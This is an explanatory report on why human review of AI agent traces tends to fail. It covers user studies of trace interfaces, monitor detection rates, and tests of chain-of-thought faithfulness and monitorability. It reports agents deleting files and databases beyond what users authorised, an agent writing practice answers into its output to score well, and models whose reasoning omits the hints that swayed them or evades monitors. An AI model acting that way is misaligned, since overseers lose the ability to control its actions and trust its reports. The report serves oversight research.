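# Why human review of AI agent decision traces tends to fail

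## What a decision trace is and what reviewing it is for

An AI agent is software in which a language model takes a goal in ordinary words, works out steps towards it and carries them out with tools such as a command line, a web browser or a database. A decision trace is the ordered record of one run of an agent: the instructions, the text the model wrote before acting, every action on an outside system and its result, and the final answer. Companies that deploy agents rely on people to read these traces, either to stop harmful actions before they happen or to find and repair the damage afterwards. The European Union's AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, as Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) note in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*. In practice, reviewers miss much of what they are meant to catch, as much because of the traces and their number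 as because of the reviewers themselves.

Older automation mostly carried out a procedure that a person had chosen. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer based on fieldwork in a biology laboratory, Passi and Singh write that users of an agent hand over discretion as well as action, because the agent also chooses how to do the job. A reviewer therefore has to check that each command ran without error and, which is harder, judge whether it was the right command.

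### The parts of a trace

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats "transcript", "trace" and "trajectory" as names for the complete record of an agent's run. A trace consists mainly of tool calls and reasoning text. A tool call is one action on an outside system, such as running a command or sending a message. Reasoning text, also called chain of thought, is what the model writes for itself before acting.

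Some researchers use "trace" more narrowly. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean the information an interface presents to the user: planned steps, descriptions of actions, summaries and screenshots. Many reviewers see only this edited version. Participants in the paper's study often missed small but consequential errors.

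In a hypothetical example, a small firm's file server is filling up, and the office manager asks an agent to make room.

| Step | Part of the trace | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instruction | Delete old export files from the shared finance folder; the disk is nearly full. |
| 2 | Reasoning text | List the folder first, then look for files that nobody has changed recently. |
| 3 | Tool call and result | List the folder. Result: 212 files, 140 of them unchanged for over a year. |
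| 4 | Reasoning text | Files unchanged for a year are old exports, so it is safe to remove them. |
| 5 | Tool call and result | Check whether any program has one of the 140 files open. Result: none. |
| 6 | Tool call and result | Delete the 140 files. Result: 140 files deleted, 38 gigabytes freed, no errors. |
| 7 | Final answer | Removed 140 old export files and freed 38 gigabytes. No file was in use. |

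One of the 140 files was a table of rates that the firm's accounting program reads once a year, in December. Nobody had changed it because nobody was supposed to. The run goes wrong at step 4, where the agent takes "unchanged for a year" to mean "no longer needed", but that step seems reasonable. Step 5 looks careful, and step 6 is what the manager asked for. Nothing in the trace shows that the accounting program needs the table, so a reviewer would have to know that already to catch the mistake.

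Real cases follow the same pattern. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of a safety feature in the company's coding agent, describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning parallel versions of a body of code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, matched them against a pattern and issued a delete command, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Anthropic calls such behaviour overeager and says it is tricky to catch, because the trace shows ordinary problem-solving that goes beyond what the user authorised, with no hostile reasoning. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports a larger loss, based on a developer's Reddit post that has since been deleted. The developer had told a coding agent to work on copies and leave the live files alone. While emptying a test folder, a very routine step, the agent followed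 links that pointed back to the live files and deleted 48,218 of them in under two minutes.

A trace is also distinct from the outcome, which is the state of the world after the run. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may end its trace by stating that it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. The outcome can also be correct when the agent's method was wrong. Passi and Singh describe a benchmark task in which an agent had to compare the walking speed of fruit flies with a light on and off. The correct method was to average each fly's speeds and then average across flies. The agent instead used one fly to represent the whole group, and its answer fell within the permitted tolerance because that fly happened to be close to the group average. The researchers noticed the error only when they reviewed how the agent had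 reached its answer. Cases like this are the best reason to read traces, because a check of the answer alone would have missed the error.

Most real traces, unlike the seven-step example, do not fit on a page. OpenAI's *Tracing*, the documentation for its trace viewer, describes a 97-second session in which an agent and two helper agents produced 11 model responses and 10 tool calls. The session used 252,468 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The models wrote only about 2,700 of them, and the rest was input, much of it probably repeated from one response to the next, so the total overstates how much a reviewer would have to read. Word count is a more direct measure. In a study that Passi and Singh cite, five cooperating agents produced a log of 90 messages and 7,230 words while answering a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

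### Four kinds of review

The phrase "human in the loop" covers very different jobs. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agentic AI, points out that it "is not a binary safeguard", because the person may approve a plan, watch a run in progress, inspect the result or investigate an incident. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, some set constraints in advance, some followed the agent as it worked and some checked the result afterwards, depending on risk, trust and time pressure. Setting constraints involves no trace. People do read traces in four situations, which differ in what the reviewer sees, when they see it and what they can still change.

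The earliest form of review is approving a single action. The agent pauses, and a permission prompt shows the reviewer one proposed tool call, perhaps with a line of explanation. The reviewer can prevent the harm entirely but has the least information. In the invented trace, the prompt would come just before step 6 and show a delete command with a list of file names. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that people cannot approve every action as agents take on longer chains of them. It recommends setting checkpoints according to risk and reversibility, alongside monitoring, batch review and AI assistance.

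An alert comes from a monitor, an automated system (usually another AI model) that reads traces and flags suspicious ones. A reviewer judges the alert later by reading the flagged trace or an extract. If the run is still going, the reviewer can halt it; otherwise the job is to contain the damage. According to IT Brief UK, a trade news site, OpenAI's internal monitor covered tens of millions of coding runs in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts for human review, many of them caused by staff deliberately provoking bad behaviour. Judging an alert can require knowledge of the field the agent works in as well as of the software. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank that uses agents to vet new clients, where the reviewer must decide whether an agent's judgement was defensible or discriminatory.

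In routine sampling, a reviewer reads traces selected by a standing rule, whether or not anything seems wrong with them. The reviewer may see the whole run, but days or weeks late, and can usually do little about that case. They can still improve later runs by writing better instructions or narrowing the agent's permissions. Sampling also lets reviewers estimate how often problems occur, including those that no monitor flags. Anthropic lists spot checks among the standard methods of human grading and notes that human judgements are used to calibrate automated graders.

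Reconstructing an incident is the only one of these jobs where the reader knows from the start that there is something to find. In December the accounting program fails, someone notices the missing table, and an investigator works back through the trace to step 6 and then to step 4. Investigators can spend hours on one run and consult other records. By then the harm has happened, so they can only restore what they can and try to prevent a repeat.

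How much the later kinds of review can achieve depends heavily on whether the action can be undone. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026) describes a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a customer's database in July 2025. The data could be restored from saved checkpoints. An executive at Rubrik, a software company that sells a tool for rolling back agents' changes, told the outlet that bank transfers and other actions outside a company's own systems are harder to undo. Agents can also do damage faster than a person can respond to an alert. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* reports that an agent working for PocketOS, a software firm, erased the firm's main database and its attached backups with one command, in nine seconds. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* observes that an agent that asks only after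 an irreversible act is notifying the person, not giving them control over the act.

### How to count hits and misses

Four rates describe how well a monitor or a human reviewer separates harmful traces from harmless ones. Suppose a monitor reads 1,000 traces, of which 20 contain a real problem.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real problem | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
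| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all traces that contain a problem, here 20 in 1,000, or 2 percent. The detection rate, also known as recall or sensitivity, is the share of real problems that the monitor catches, here 16 of 20, or 80 percent. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless traces that it flags, here 49 of 980, or 5 percent. Precision is the share of flagged traces that contain a problem, here 16 of 65, or about 25 percent. People easily confuse the last two. In this example, about 75 percent of alerts are false even though the false-positive rate is 5 percent.

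Anthropic has published two of these rates for the monitor behind auto mode, which checks an agent's actions before they run. The monitor wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 real tool calls by employees, and it let through 17 percent of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, a detection rate of 83 percent. The 17 percent is a rough estimate because it is based on about nine misses. The two rates are not enough to calculate precision, which also depends on how common such actions are. Anthropic collected the 52 actions separately, so their number does not show how often they occur.

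### The argument against relying on review

The case that human review tends to fail starts from what it needs in order to succeed. Review prevents or corrects harm only if:

1. the relevant trace reaches a person;
2. the trace shows what happened;
3. the person understands it;
4. the person is attentive and acts.

Suppose each of the four conditions holds in 80 percent of harmful cases. If the conditions were independent, all four would hold in about 41 percent of those cases (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and review would fail in the other 59 percent or so.

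The conditions are not independent, so 41 percent is only an illustration. If the same difficult cases fail every condition, perhaps because long traces both confuse and tire readers, the overall figure could be as high as 80 percent. If each condition fails in a different fifth of the cases, only 20 percent get through. Meeting one condition can also make another harder to meet. If an organisation sends its reviewers more traces, the relevant one is more likely to reach a person, but each trace gets less attention. When conditions are dependent, multiplying their rates gives the exact overall figure only if each rate is measured on just the cases that met the earlier conditions. A laboratory study that gives every participant a faulty trace comes close to measuring comprehension this way. It is a weaker guide to attention, because people who know they are in a study may read more carefully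 than they would at work.

Cranor's *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, which predates AI agents, describes a similar chain for computer security warnings. A warning works only if the user notices it, keeps paying attention to it, understands it, knows what to do and applies that knowledge at the right moment. Cranor cautions that the sequence is not strictly linear, because people skip and repeat steps. Simply multiplying four probabilities therefore doesn't account for a reviewer who is puzzled by an alert and rereads the trace.

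Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) come closer to this report's argument in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They argue that an overseer is effective only with sufficient causal power over the system or its effects, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control (which includes the ability to keep paying attention) and fitting intentions. Their knowledge condition covers whether the trace is delivered, accurate and understood. The four conditions set out earlier in this report do not fully cover causal power, so they are not sufficient. A reviewer may receive, understand and respond to an accurate trace and still be unable to recall a bank transfer.

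Strictly speaking, "only if" is also slightly too strong. An office manager who refuses every bulk deletion on principle would have saved the rate table without understanding anything about it. But in that case a fixed rule prevents the deletion, and software could apply the rule without a reader.

"Tends to fail" describes typical practice, with the traces, workloads and tools that reviewers usually have. Review can still work. Sterz and colleagues describe the research on human oversight as mixed and point to studies in which operators caught automated systems' errors. The biologists in Passi and Singh's account caught the fruit-fly shortcut by examining how the agent had worked, on a task they knew well and had designed themselves. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies automated checks partly by the fact that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts,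 but it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

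## Whether reviewers understand the traces they read

Even a complete trace is of little use to an attentive reviewer who misunderstands it. Researchers who test understanding measure at least four things: whether readers can recall the agent's steps, whether they can explain why it took one of them, whether they find an error, and how confident they feel. A reader can do well on some of these measures and badly on others. The office manager in the earlier example could recall every step, explain why the agent deleted the files, and feel fully confident, yet still miss the error, approve the run, and lose the rate table.

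Review depends on the ability to find the agent's errors, which is also the hardest ability to test. A tester can check answers about the agent's steps against the trace, but has to establish what the agent should have done before testing whether reviewers can find errors.

### Missed errors in everyday tasks

The most detailed evidence on error finding comes from three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, each with 12 participants. Eight people took part in both of the first two studies, and the third had 12 new participants. They all used Magentic-UI, an experimental agent that browses the web and shows its user an edited trace of the kind described earlier. All of them worked for a large technology firm and were already familiar with agents, so they probably read traces better than most users.

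In the first study, which resembled everyday use, each participant ran three tasks at once: adding a pizza to an online shopping cart, collecting every tuna appetiser on a recipe site into a file, and calculating how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical faults, the participant and the agent together got the pizza task wrong in one of nine attempts, the recipe task in five of ten and the aquarium task in ten of twelve.

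The mistakes were easy to overlook. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items in the cart and the participant believed it, but the cart held two. Most of the recipe failures happened because the agent never scrolled to the section with appetisers, although its heading was visible. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and used an estimate. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of the three reached the correct answer.

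These figures measure how often the person and the agent failed as a team, so they overstate how often people misread the trace. A participant who spotted the estimated price but couldn't correct the calculation still counts as a failure. Others noticed a warning sign but didn't act on it, including one who saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust the result anyway.

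### Why a reasonable process was persuasive

In the second study, the researchers gave participants finished runs and asked whether the agent's answer was correct. They tested three kinds of summary, each with the full trace available beside it. A flowchart showed the main actions in order. A "citation" display gave the answer with a written justification, linked to screenshots. A "specification" listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made.

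| Display | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Participants could also reply that they had too little information, which the researchers accepted as correct for some tasks. The percentages for wrong answers are 9, 12 and 15 of 23 judgements. Each display also had its own tasks, so some of the difference may reflect harder questions. Even so, people with the flowchart accepted nearly every right answer and missed most wrong ones, as one would expect if they leaned towards approval.

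When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". Judging an answer by the process has some basis, because a bad plan usually produces a bad answer, and some participants did catch errors this way. One noticed that the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had children, which the task required. But a good plan is weak evidence that the agent carried out each step properly. The flowchart made the plan prominent and left much of the execution in screenshots that readers had to open.

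One participant said they double-checked when the agent's path differed from the one they would have taken. Such a reader would therefore give the least scrutiny to an agent that followed the usual route to a wrong answer. Other participants accepted wrong answers because supporting evidence was on the screen. Several did not look at every screenshot behind a claim, and some believed they had checked thoroughly when they had missed relevant information.

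### Confidence and accuracy

The researchers then built a new interface around the specification that linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant trace lines, screenshots and websites. The 12 newcomers each judged eight finished runs, four with the original interface and four with the new one. Half of the agent's answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per run and could use a web browser freely.

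The paper reports its results as Hedges' g, a measure of how far apart two averages are compared with the usual spread of the scores:

g = c × (average with new interface − average with old interface) ÷ standard deviation

The factor c corrects for small samples and is slightly below 1. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. When participants correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the old. The 41-second difference is about 0.67 of the standard deviation of 62 seconds. The correction reduces this to 0.65, so g = −0.65, with the minus sign showing that times fell. Across all judgements, times fell by only about 12 seconds (g = −0.29).

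Accuracy hardly changed, rising from 73 to 77 percent (g = 0.18), or from 35 to 37 correct judgements out of 48. With the new interface, all 11 mistakes were wrong answers that people accepted. The paper's averages for the old interface fit 11 such mistakes and two right answers that people rejected. On that reckoning, participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54 percent) with each interface, though they found errors sooner with the new one.

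Confidence changed more than accuracy did. Participants rated it from 1 to 7 after each judgement.

| Judgement | Average confidence, old interface | Average confidence, new interface |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Rejected a wrong answer | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Accepted a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The new interface raised people's confidence most when they missed an error (g = 0.85). With the old interface, people who accepted an answer were noticeably less sure when it was wrong, so their doubt was some indication of an error. With the new one, they were about equally sure whether the answer was right or wrong. Asking reviewers to pass doubtful cases to a colleague would therefore have helped little under the new interface.

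The researchers acknowledge that the study had limited statistical power. The 95 percent confidence interval for the rise in confidence on missed errors runs from 0.01 to 1.88, so the true effect could be negligible or very large. The interval for the time saved in finding errors runs from −1.54 to 0.12, which includes zero, so there may have been no saving. Many participants used the browser to do the task themselves, which may have narrowed the difference in accuracy between the interfaces. Several said they would not make that effort in daily life.

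The researchers suggest that green ticks marking requirements as met may have reassured participants too much. They had added the ticks by hand based on the agent's own account of the run, so a requirement got a tick even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. Participants also tended to check things with a clear right answer, such as arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere in the run.

### Displays that improved comprehension

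Other studies from 2026 report larger benefits from better displays. *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative because it measured recall, comprehension and error recognition separately. The team built Trace2Flow, which redraws a finished run as a graph, with boxes for operations and lines showing which result feeds into which later step. Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed recorded runs, some in an ordinary chat view and some with the graph as well. The chat view contained the request, a progress checklist and the final output.

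With the graph, participants recalled 94 percent of the agent's major steps, against 78 percent without it. They answered 82 percent of questions about the process correctly, against 57 percent, and rated their own understanding at 4.47 out of 5, against 3.88. They correctly judged that the task had gone wrong in 15 of 23 sessions with the graph and 7 of 23 without it, though the gain depended on the kind of error.

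| Task | What went wrong | Recognised in chat view | Recognised with graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort news articles by topic | The request swapped the destinations of relevant and irrelevant articles | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Catalogue books | The request left out a separate sheet for non-fiction | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Add new customer reviews to a table | The agent read the existing reviews but did not use them to filter out old ones | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
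| Screen job applicants | The agent treated a fictional place in a CV as part of Europe | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

Swapped destinations and a missing sheet change the shape of the graph, and most people who had the graph noticed these errors. One participant said of the two branches for the books, "There should be a third branch." A fictional place name doesn't change the shape, and the graph made little difference to whether people noticed it. The unused customer reviews appeared in the graph as a missing connection between two steps, but most people overlooked it.

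Better understanding went together with better error detection in this study, though people still misjudged 8 of the 23 runs they reviewed with the graph. Every run contained an error, so the study could not measure false alarms, and a participant who distrusted every run would have had a perfect score. The graph also showed the inputs and outputs of individual steps, which the chat view did not, so part of the benefit may have come from the extra information rather than the visual layout.

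Accuracy also varied with how participants used the material. Those who checked only the final output judged correctly in 1 of 10 sessions. Those who compared sources, for example the request with the output, were right in 17 of 23 sessions. Two participants relied on the graph alone, and both were wrong. Participants chose their own methods, so careful reviewers may have been more likely both to compare sources and to judge correctly.

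Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, tested VibeTrace, which displays a coding agent's work as a branching diagram. Twenty participants answered one multiple-choice question about each of ten excerpts from real coding sessions. With VibeTrace, they got 95 percent right and averaged 44.0 seconds per question, compared with 76 percent and 99.7 seconds with the coding tool's ordinary log. The questions covered what the agent had done, where an error was and what had caused it. The paper combines all three types in one score, so the result does not show how much each ability improved. Asking where an error is also reveals that there is one, which a reviewer of routine traces would not know.

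Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGUI*, tested something closer to looking up facts. They asked eight people about an agent's activity, use of time, files, terminal commands and technical problems. Accuracy was 93 percent with AgentGUI and 80 percent with an existing dashboard, and the average time per question fell from 145 to 90 seconds. Both interfaces offered the same categories of information, and the quiz told participants where to look. In one of the runs, the agent had broken its instructions by writing the answers to its practice questions into its final product. It scored 100 percent on those questions and then 42 percent on new ones. The test did not measure how many readers would have objected to this unprompted.

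Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, studied research runs that last for hours. Atlas draws the agent's decisions as a tree, including the directions it postponed or ruled out, and links each decision to the papers, experiments and findings that came from it. Fourteen researchers used both Atlas and a standard workspace of chat and documents. They rated how well they could see what the agent had decided, and why, at a median of 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 with the standard workspace. Their median workload score, on a 20-point scale, was 8.8 with Atlas and 12.0 without it. With Atlas, every participant also felt more confident about identifying the next step in the research.

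The log in the standard workspace described the same abandoned directions, but participants struggled to find them, so Atlas made existing information easier to use. However, its reported gains are users' own ratings. Misplaced confidence rose among Magentic-UI users, so a feeling of understanding is weak evidence that people would catch more errors.

### What makes traces hard to judge

The most obvious difficulty is the amount of material. In one 90-minute run in the Atlas study, the agent collected 207 papers, produced 24 hypotheses, 40 experiments and 29 findings, and postponed or ruled out 59 other options. Thirteen of the 14 participants said they usually skimmed an agent's output and concentrated on what looked important, and only two read it from beginning to end. In the first Magentic-UI study, people described the traces as wordy and repetitive, and one said it was hard to go back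 after missing a point.

Shortening the trace creates a different problem, because the summary may omit the error. Participants in the second Magentic-UI study liked the full trace least but ranked it best for checking an answer. People using the specification opened the full trace eight times, those using the flowchart four times, and those using the citation display twice. When six of the Atlas participants later tried the system in their own work, one concluded from a chat summary that an experiment had run successfully. The more detailed record showed that the agent had never retrieved the intended dataset. A model can also write the explanation, as in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026), but the reader still depends on what the model includes.

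Reviewers may also lack context that no display of the trace can provide. In two Trace2Flow tasks, the agent followed the written request, but the request was wrong. Participants could discover this only because the researchers had also given them a description of what the user wanted. A company reviewer with only the trace would see an agent following its instructions. Standards of success can also vary from person to person. One Magentic-UI user noticed that the agent had found only five of six suitable recipes and considered that good enough, but a colleague reviewing the same run might have called it a failure.

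An agent makes many choices that its trace doesn't identify as choices. The aquarium's prices varied by day, and residents of Washington State paid less. Magentic-UI consistently treated the family as non-residents, apparently because claiming residency meant ticking a box on the website. It consistently treated the user as a resident when a children's museum listed all its prices on one page. Only two of the 12 participants noticed the assumption about the aquarium. The system had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. Asking the user about every such choice would interrupt them constantly, so the researchers listed the assumptions for people to read afterwards. Participants liked the list, and two used it to find errors.

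Some errors are visible only to people who know the subject, and a reader without that background could follow every step and see nothing odd. A researcher interviewed for the Atlas project described a single faulty condition in a program that invalidated an experiment. An expert in the field caught it because the result looked suspicious. Another researcher discovered by accident that an agent had limited a sample to 20 cases when the design called for 2,000.

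A step the agent failed to take is the hardest thing for a reviewer to see, because the trace contains no line for it. Examples are the appetiser section that the agent never opened and the customer reviews that it never used. To notice such a gap, the reviewer must already expect the missing step. One participant in the third Magentic-UI study said that they could check individual facts but had to trust that the agent's search was complete. The specification helped a little by marking requirements for which the agent had found no information. The graph in Trace2Flow helped when the user's goal implied a definite number of branches. Neither display could list every source that an agent might have consulted on the open web.

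### How much a better interface can fix

Some might object that these studies mostly expose poor displays, and the evidence supports much of that objection. People worked more easily with the same information in Atlas and AgentGUI than in the older interface. Trace2Flow roughly doubled the number of failures that people recognised. The accuracy result for the redesigned Magentic-UI was disappointing, but the study had only 12 participants, and its confidence interval of −0.52 to 0.94 leaves room for a large improvement.

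Reviewers still missed many errors with the better displays. People caught 54 percent of wrong answers with the redesigned Magentic-UI and recognised 65 percent of failed runs with Trace2Flow, both below the 80 percent assumed for each condition in the earlier illustration. Conditions were favourable, since the users were experienced, the tasks were few and short, and people were explicitly asked to judge the result. The researchers chose tasks with errors, some of them subtle, so these figures are not estimates of detection rates at work. They do show that a person can see an agent's steps clearly and still approve a bad result.

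The remaining errors are also evidence against relying on visual changes alone. Drawing a run as a graph exposes a missing branch, but a recruiter can't learn from the graph that a town is fictional, and an office manager can't learn that the accounting program needs an old file. To catch those errors, the reviewer needs outside knowledge, or the interface must include a record from another system. A display also depends on accurate information. The ticks in the redesigned Magentic-UI repeated the agent's claims, including the false ones, and the clearer layout made them easier to read but no more reliable.

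## Whether the trace records what the agent did and why

Every decision trace mixes the agent's own claims, like those behind Magentic-UI's false ticks, with entries written by other software, such as the result of a command. Four properties that people often confuse with one another determine how far a reviewer can rely on the trace.

| Property | Question | A trace that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
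| Readability | Can the reviewer follow the text? | The reasoning text is full of abbreviations that only the developers know. |
| Faithfulness | Does the reasoning text report the considerations that produced the action? | The agent acts on a remark in an email and gives a different reason. |
| Completeness | Does the trace contain every action and result? | The log keeps each command but drops what came back. |
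| Integrity | Is the record still as the system first wrote it? | An entry changed after the run. |

A trace can be readable, unaltered and complete, with every command and result included, and still not be faithful. Suppose the office manager's agent removed the 140 files only because their subfolder was named "old, can go", but its reasoning text gives their age as the reason. A manager who believes the trace may tell the agent to stop judging files by age, and the agent will still remove the next folder with a careless name.

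Researchers also mistake readable text for an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought also treated it as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did.

### Missing and altered records

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) says an investigator needs activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. Public incident databases depend on voluntary reports, which usually leave out reasoning text because it may be sensitive. In one of the paper's examples, a coding agent fails to fix a bug because the software around it did not pass on all the error messages. A reviewer with the full error log might blame the agent for ignoring a message it never received, so a complete trace has to show what reached the agent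 as well as what happened.

Traces often lack the agent's reasoning text, as many developers now give customers only a summary of it. Even the summaries can be missing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that up to 80 percent of them were absent on long simulated cyber runs when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model before its release in September 2026. The institute warned that such gaps, if they persist in ordinary use, could undermine monitoring that relies on the summaries.

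A reviewer cannot judge a trace's integrity just by reading it, because a false entry can look like a true one. Checking it requires a second record, stored where the agent cannot write. Investigators of the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, found altered records.

### Testing faithfulness with hints

Nobody can look up the real reason for a model's answer, so researchers set up cases where they know part of the reason. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, note its answer, then ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours A. If the model switches to A, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning text mentions the hint.

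faithfulness rate = switches to the hinted answer that the reasoning text attributes to the hint ÷ all switches to the hinted answer

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known version of this test in 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in their results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answer 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Unfaithful reasoning texts tended to be longer than faithful ones, so a reviewer can't take length as a sign of openness.

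Those models are now old, and the method could overstate how many answers a hint changed. For *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same 198 science questions twice without hints. It got 52 wrong the first time and 16 of those right the second time. If a hint had pointed to the right answer, the test could have counted these switches as its effect. Suppose 100 answers switch to the hinted option, but 30 would have switched anyway. If the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 35 of the other 70 cases, the raw rate is 35 percent, but the rate among answers the hint changed is 50 percent. Chen and colleagues corrected for chance but assumed that random switches spread evenly across the options, when they favour the right one.

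Young's own test covered 12 open-weight models. Each answered 498 questions in seven versions, one plain and six with different hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed 10,276 answers, about 29 percent of the hinted runs. The faithfulness rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Across all models, the rate was lowest, at 35.5 percent, when the hint was an earlier answer by the model itself. Agents constantly work from their own earlier output, so this result may matter most for long runs, although Young tested single questions.

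It also matters which part of the trace people read. A keyword search found acknowledgements in 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. These rates are approximate, since the overall results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points when Young classified the same 10,276 cases by three methods.

Anthropic had stated that its newer models followed hints too rarely for the test to work. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, checked this in 2026 with an automated research system that ran experiments a person had designed. All thirty models tested still followed hints. They acknowledged wrong hints more often than right ones, by a median of 34 percentage points, or 19 after excluding questions that a model sometimes got right unaided. This is mildly good news for reviewers, who care most about the influences that lead to errors. Open-weight models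 were the most likely to acknowledge the hints they followed. OpenAI's GPT-5 was fairly reliable in acknowledging them, but the newer GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints at some of the higher rates in the test and rarely mentioned them. OpenAI shows only summaries of its models' reasoning, so the summaries may have left out mentions of the hints.

Redwood Research could not reproduce the published figures for DeepSeek-R1. An AI model judged whether each reasoning text acknowledged the hint, and a recent judge rated R1 far more faithful than an older judge did on the same transcripts. The older judge's rate was close to the 39 percent published in 2025. Without an independent record of what influenced R1, nobody can tell which judge was right, so the 39 percent is best read as one estimate among several.

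The usual rate also leaves out every case in which the answer stays the same. These made up 67 to 76 percent of cases in *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, and many models failed to mention the misleading cue there too. They may have ignored the cue, which would leave little to report, or they may have considered and rejected it, which a reviewer would want to know.

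### GPT-6 Astra writes less down

OpenAI measures a broader property it calls monitorability, which is how well a monitor can tell what a model did from the material the monitor reads. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning text. OpenAI cautions that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and adds that its other evaluations suggest Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol.

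Some of the decline appeared without any such instruction. In the tests that the system card describes, GPT-5.6 Sol served as the monitor and answered questions about finished runs, such as whether a hint had influenced an answer or whether a coding run had cheated. The score combines two of the rates defined earlier:

g-mean² = detection rate × (1 − false-positive rate)

A monitor with a detection rate of 80 percent and a false-positive rate of 5 percent would score 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76, and one that flagged everything would score zero.

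When the monitor could read only the reasoning text, it scored lower on Astra than on Sol at most text lengths. It also generally scored lower on Astra when it could read the full trace. When it could read only the actions and final answers, it scored higher on Astra, though OpenAI attributes part of that difference to the monitor's mistakes on Sol's runs.

The decline came mainly from Astra's shorter reasoning texts, some of them empty or nearly so, which left out or weakened the evidence. Most of the gap closed when longer texts of equal length were compared. It persisted in a few tasks, including a set of health questions on the influence of a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers to these questions, but the reasoning text gave what looked like an independent rationale. Astra's final answers cited the influence more often than Sol's did, so a reviewer might have found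 in the answer what the reasoning text lacked. In Young's tests, however, the reasoning text was a better place to look for such influences than the final answer.

Astra's reasoning text was also a little harder to read than that of earlier models. The UK AI Security Institute could generally understand it but found it more compressed, with more phrases whose meaning was unclear. Some of these phrases would make sense to a reader who knew the context.

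### The case that reasoning text is still informative

METR accepts that models leave influences out of their reasoning text but argues that the text is still useful, comparing it to a scratchpad. A model can use a hint that says "the answer is A" without working anything out, so it has little need to write about the hint. But if the hint is a puzzle, the model has to write down the steps to solve it, and a reader can see them.

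To test this, the researchers replaced the multiple-choice questions with hard maths problems whose answers were whole numbers, which made correct guesses unlikely. They kept only the problems that a model had failed all ten times. They also wrote 131 clues, from plain statements of the answer to small puzzles. One puzzle gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The researchers measured whether each model could solve each clue without writing anything first.

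The researchers examined 21,272 runs in which the model could not have used the clue without written reasoning. The model plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed its main steps in only three of them, or about one in 7,000. A separate AI model read the reasoning text and output, without seeing the clue, and judged whether the first model had used one. It detected 99.3 percent of the runs in which a clue was used, with a false-positive rate of 3.8 percent. The detection rate was still about 99 percent for clues simple enough to use without writing anything.

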